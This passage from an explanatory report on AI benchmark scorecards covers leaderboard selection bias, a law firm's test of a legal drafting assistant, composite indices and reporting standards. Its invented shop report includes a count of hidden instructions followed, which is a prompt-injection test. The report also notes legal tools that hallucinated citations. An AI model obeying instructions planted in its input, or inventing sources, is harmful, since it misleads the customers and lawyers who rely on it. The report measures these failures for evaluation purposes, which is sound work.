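Luck probably accounts for only a small part of the 100 points. With 2,000 votes against equal rivals, an Elo rating has a standard error of about 8 points, and the luckiest of ten equal versions would gain about 12. The rest would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the versions. Rivals who can't test as many versions are at a disadvantage, even though a provider is entitled to release the one people prefer. A version chosen to please Arena's voters also may not be the best for other work.

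LMArena disputed parts of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, replying that fresh votes quickly remove the selection bias. This is correct for gains due to luck, since a lucky gain of 12 points after 2,000 votes shrinks to 6 after another 2,000, and to about 1 after 18,000. LMArena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that the provider releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, because providers could still try dozens of versions and leave the bad scores unpublished.

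The rules have changed since. The operators kept private testing but said that all providers may use it. If a provider tested more than ten models in parallel, they promised to mark its score as provisional until the released model has 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025 they have also kept a public log of changes to their method, as their policy announced (LMArena, 2025). The site, now called Arena, requires providers that want a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

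These rules make it harder to test one model and release another, but they don't remove the advantage of trying many versions. A scorecard builder can reduce that advantage by asking each developer how many versions it tested, running the chosen version once on items that no developer has seen, and publishing the score from those items.

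## Reporting results for a particular decision

A ranking that survives all of these checks still doesn't tell a buyer what to do. In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Reynolds (2026) separates three questions about any total:

1. Do the parts share a scale, so that a gain of 0.05 is worth the same in each?
2. Are the trade-offs acceptable? No law firm would let a high maths score make up for a legal citation that doesn't exist.
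3. Does the result extend to the intended use? A total with sensible scales and weights may still be a poor guide to a new task, a changed system or a later year.

A builder can answer the first two with exchange rates and floors. The third needs evidence from the buyer's own work.

### A law firm's test

Reynolds uses the invented firm mentioned earlier, an employment-law group in Ontario, to show what this evidence looks like. The firm is considering an assistant that searches its legal database and drafts one-page memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The developer's high benchmark score comes from questions that included the source text, so it doesn't show whether the assistant can find the right cases.

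Adding a second good result may not help. Suppose the model answers 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in the assistant's drafts. If the assistant leaves out a controlling case in a fifth of its memos, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are still defective. Real products have had similar problems. Reynolds cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, although vendors had advertised such tools as free of hallucinations.

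The firm therefore tests the assistant on 200 past requests of each kind. Before anyone sees a draft, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The assistant answers every request twice, the second time with similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Lawyers review the drafts, and scorers then check the final versions without knowing which condition each memo came from. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a real source, a cited passage doesn't support the claim or a required authority is missing.

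The firm tolerates defects in 3% of final memos and sets the rule for a verdict in advance:

- supported, if the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no citation in a final memo leads nowhere
- defeated, if the lower bound is above 3% or such a citation remains
- unresolved, in all other cases

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Bound | Verdict |
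|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | Defeated |

Pooling all four rows would give a defect rate of 45 in 800, or 5.6%, and lead the firm to reject a use that works. A single figure for the effect of review would be just as misleading, because review reduced defects from 38 to 1 in one row but only from 52 to 18 in another. "Unresolved" is a useful verdict because it shows the firm where more test cases could settle the question.

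The firm chose the 3% itself, and no benchmark could supply that figure. The verdicts also don't confirm the developer's benchmark, because the firm tested only one assistant and can't know whether a model with a higher score would have written better memos. For this decision, the firm's own test replaces the benchmark score.

### Equal averages with different failures

An average can also hide what a buyer needs to know about individual items. Reynolds describes three systems that each answer the same 100 items under normal and altered conditions with no change in average score.

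- The first system's score stays the same on every item.
- The second improves by 0.2 on 50 items and gets worse by 0.2 on the other 50.
- The third also stays the same on every item, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.8 under both conditions.

The average absolute change, which ignores direction, is 0.2 for the second system and zero for the others, so it shows that the second is unstable. The third system's serious failures were there from the start, so no measure of change can reveal them, and a buyer needs a report of the failures themselves.

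The second pattern occurs in real data. Reynolds reports results from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), who added irrelevant text to benchmark items. Across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, but the median item-level change was 6.8 points. The pairings share models and items, so they don't show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

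### Whether composites predict usefulness

Few buyers can run a study like the law firm's for every candidate, so they need to know whether a published composite can help them find the right systems. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on routine office work, such as extracting figures from spreadsheets and querying databases. The test had 19 question templates with 30 random variations each, and Roig ran most configurations through it eight times. For 24 models, Roig compared the results with version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and concluded that the index was an unreliable guide to performance on such work.

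That conclusion is too harsh. Roig doesn't report a correlation, but the two published tables give a rank correlation of about 0.56. Most of the disagreement comes from two models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was second from the bottom on the index but second from the top on the office tasks, and Llama 3.1 70B also did far better on the office tasks than on the index. Without these two, the correlation is about 0.86. Excluding them after seeing the results overstates the agreement, but the other 22 models did rank similarly on both.

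A buyer who had tested the index's top six would have found the best model for the office tasks and missed the second best. The study is also limited because Roig works for Kamiwaza, the company behind the new benchmark, and only one of the models was a commercial one accessed over the internet. Artificial Analysis has also since replaced most of the tests in its index.

The wording of a task sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. On one database question, models averaged 19.6 correct answers out of 30. After Roig advised them to inspect the database's structure first and gave a confusing column a clearer name, the average rose to 29.3. The small model Qwen3 4B went from 1 to 26. Similar hints on a harder question lowered the score of the model that did best overall, so a buyer has to test such changes too.

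Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, compared a composite with outside signals. They scored 50 AI agents on benchmarks, adoption, public sentiment and the health of the surrounding software project. A composite that includes adoption would predict popularity partly by containing it, so they tested a reduced version with only benchmarks and sentiment. For the 35 agents with public code, its rank correlations were:

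| Outside signal | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stars on GitHub, where developers share code | 0.52 |
| Questions on Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum | 0.49 |
| Installations in the code editor VS Code | 0.44 |

With 35 agents, a correlation of 0.52 is consistent with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7. The evidence for the last result is even weaker, because only 11 of the agents had any installations.

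All three signals measure popularity, which also depends on price and marketing. Agents without published benchmark results got a neutral benchmark score of 0.5, so only sentiment distinguished them from one another. The test also didn't cover the full composite. Among the 11 agents with results on SWE-bench Verified, the full composite had almost no correlation with those results (0.03). Gao and colleagues attribute this largely to closed products such as Devin, which got zero for adoption because outsiders couldn't observe it.

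We therefore don't yet know whether composites predict usefulness. To test this directly, researchers would give many systems the same real jobs, measure the remaining defects and the staff time spent, and check whether the composite scores predicted either. The sample size would be the number of systems. Testing one system on thousands of jobs couldn't answer the question, because its composite score would be the same for every job.

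### Totals, profiles, floors and described levels

The way a scorecard displays its results should depend on the decision.

| Display | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single total | A first sort of many systems | Hides failures and trade-offs |
| Profile | A buyer who knows which qualities matter | Leaves the weighing to the reader |
| Floors, then a ranking | A job with unacceptable failures | Someone must justify each floor |
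| Described levels | Explaining progress to the public | Coarse and slow to update |

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI on nine human abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, without combining the ratings into a total. Each ability has five described levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to every aspect of the human ability (level 5). The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that experts filled the gaps where no suitable tests existed.

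A policymaker can learn more from a written description than from "67%". Human abilities also change little, so the scales shouldn't need replacing whenever systems master a benchmark. But the levels are very broad, and the 2025 edition placed current AI between levels 2 and 3 on all nine scales. A system needs only most of the aspects described at a level to receive that rating, so a rating of 3 doesn't guarantee any particular one. The ratings also describe the best AI of any kind, so they can't help someone choose between two products.

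The indicators are also out of date. The OECD finalised them in November 2024 and planned a first update for early 2026, but in July 2026 its website still presented them as a beta version. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says that reasoning models such as o3 will not be covered until the next edition.

Profiles need care too, especially when a builder draws them as radar charts. These charts place each score on its own spoke and connect the points. With five equally spaced spokes, the enclosed area is

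area = ½ × sin 72° × (sum of the products of neighbouring scores)

Suppose a system scores 0.9 on three qualities and 0.3 on two. In the order 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, the products of adjacent scores add up to 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.27 + 0.09 + 0.27 = 2.25. In the order 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, they add up to 1.89. The first chart encloses 19% more area for the same five scores.

The order of the spokes can change which of two systems looks better. A system that scores 0.65 on everything has a sum of 2.11, so its shape is smaller than the one in the first chart and larger than the one in the second. Area also exaggerates differences, because doubling every score makes the shape four times as large. A bar chart with a common baseline avoids both problems and has room for intervals.

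### What reporting standards ask for

Current standards mostly cover how to run and document a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is draft voluntary guidance that was open for comment until March 31, 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In a separate statistical report, NIST warns that common methods rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge uncertainty, so evaluators should report uncertainty intervals and explain what they cover.

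Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to show what information is missing from published results. They treat each result as a claim and each empty field as a claim not made. Scores usually lack context such as the prompts, the text-generation settings, the evaluator's identity, the materials needed to repeat the test and the scope within which the result is valid. The cards have separate views for researchers and other readers, and the team has applied them to 101,843 results from 5,816 models. The similarly named *EvalCards* (2025) is a different proposal for standardised reporting.

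These documents mostly leave it to others to apply results to a particular decision. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI evaluation bodies, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, along with adversarial safety tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out disclosure principles for all evaluators, from developers to government agencies.

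Reynolds proposes recording not just the system, the test cases and the conditions, but also the intended use, any differences from the test that might keep the result from applying to that use, the rule for reaching a verdict and the changes that would require a new test. No single organisation can supply all of this. The developer knows which version it tested and has the item-level results, but only the buyer can sample its own requests and see which errors its staff miss.

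### The company's card as a one-page report

The card at the start had five percentages and an overall score of 92.2%. The report below replaces it with results for one purpose and adds a rival system for comparison. All details and figures are invented.

| | |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing an assistant for an online shop, to answer customers' emails and write promotional lines in English |
| Systems | E: the company's system, version 4.2. F: a rival, version 7.0. Both at medium effort with the same instructions. Both can read orders; neither can pay refunds |
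| Test | New questions from three shops, one run each, in the same harness. An outside tester ran it on November 9–13, 2026 |
| Grading | Two shop employees, who didn't know which system had answered; a third settled disagreements |
| Human comparison | Shop staff calculated 288 of 300 refunds correctly. Ten people gave eight different ideas per promotional request |
| Floors for replies sent unchecked | Upper end of the interval below 5% for wrong answers and below 1% for hidden instructions followed |
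| Known gaps | No long conversations, no other languages, no persistent attackers. The intervals treat questions as independent |
| Data | The tester supplies all answers and grades on request |
| Retest | After any change of version, instructions or permissions |

| Quality | Measure | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Correct refund calculations out of 300, with the rules supplied | 282 (91–96%) | 264 (84–91%) |
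| Knowledge | 400 questions on products and customers' rights: right, wrong, declined | 316, 6, 78 | 332, 44, 24 |
| | Share of wrong answers | 1.5% (0.7–3.2%) | 11% (8.3–14.4%) |
| Creativity | Promotional lines out of 100 that shopkeepers could use | 62 (52–71%) | 84 (76–90%) |
| | Different ideas in ten identical requests, on average | 3 | 6 |
| Efficiency | Cost per correct refund calculation, November 2026 list prices | 5 cents | 1 cent |
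| Safety | Hidden instructions followed out of 1,000 | 0 (0–0.4%) | 7 (0.3–1.4%) |
| | Harmless emails refused out of 200 | 14 (4–11%) | 4 (1–5%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. This page is much longer than the card, but it contains the answers to the eight questions about where a score comes from.

### Two shops, two choices

A furniture retailer that gets 10,000 questions a month and wants to send replies without checking them should choose E. F's rate of wrong answers fails the floor even at the low end of its interval, and F's result for hidden instructions is unresolved. If the retailer's questions resemble those in the test, E would give about 150 wrong answers a month and F about 1,100.

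Because E is more cautious, it would decline about 1,950 of the questions, compared with 600 for F, and staff would have to answer those. If the retailer could tolerate only 1% wrong answers, the test wouldn't justify choosing E either, because the interval for its rate of wrong answers runs from 0.7% to 3.2%. The retailer would then need more test questions or a person to check the replies.

The owner of a small gift shop reads every draft before sending it and mostly wants promotional lines. She should probably choose F, which wrote more usable lines and repeated itself less. The floors for unchecked replies don't apply to her. But she needs to know her products well enough to spot F's wrong answers, because the success of a review can vary a lot, as the law firm's example showed. If she doesn't, E is the better choice for her emails.

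### The case for keeping a total

Readers will calculate a total anyway, which is a good argument for publishing one. In the report above, a hurried reader might average the rates of correct refunds, right answers, usable lines, hidden instructions resisted and harmless emails answered. The average is 85.6% for E and 90.5% for F, so the furniture retailer would choose F, which fails the retailer's floors.

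The OECD displays its nine scales without a total, but in 2026 it also built a total from them, the "AI Capability Gap index", by mapping the scales to the requirements of different occupations. A lower value means that AI is closer to what an occupation requires.

Other people can check a published rule, but not a ranking that a manager has worked out in their head. The tester could state that the total excludes any system that falls below a floor for the intended use, and gives refunds and promotional lines half the weight each. For the gift shop, F would lead by 86 to 78. An owner who disagrees with the weights can calculate that E leads only if promotional lines count for less than about 21%.

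People may quote the total without its rule. A builder can make this less likely by putting the use in the score's name, such as "score for shops that check every draft", and by printing "fails floor" instead of a number for any system that isn't acceptable for that use.
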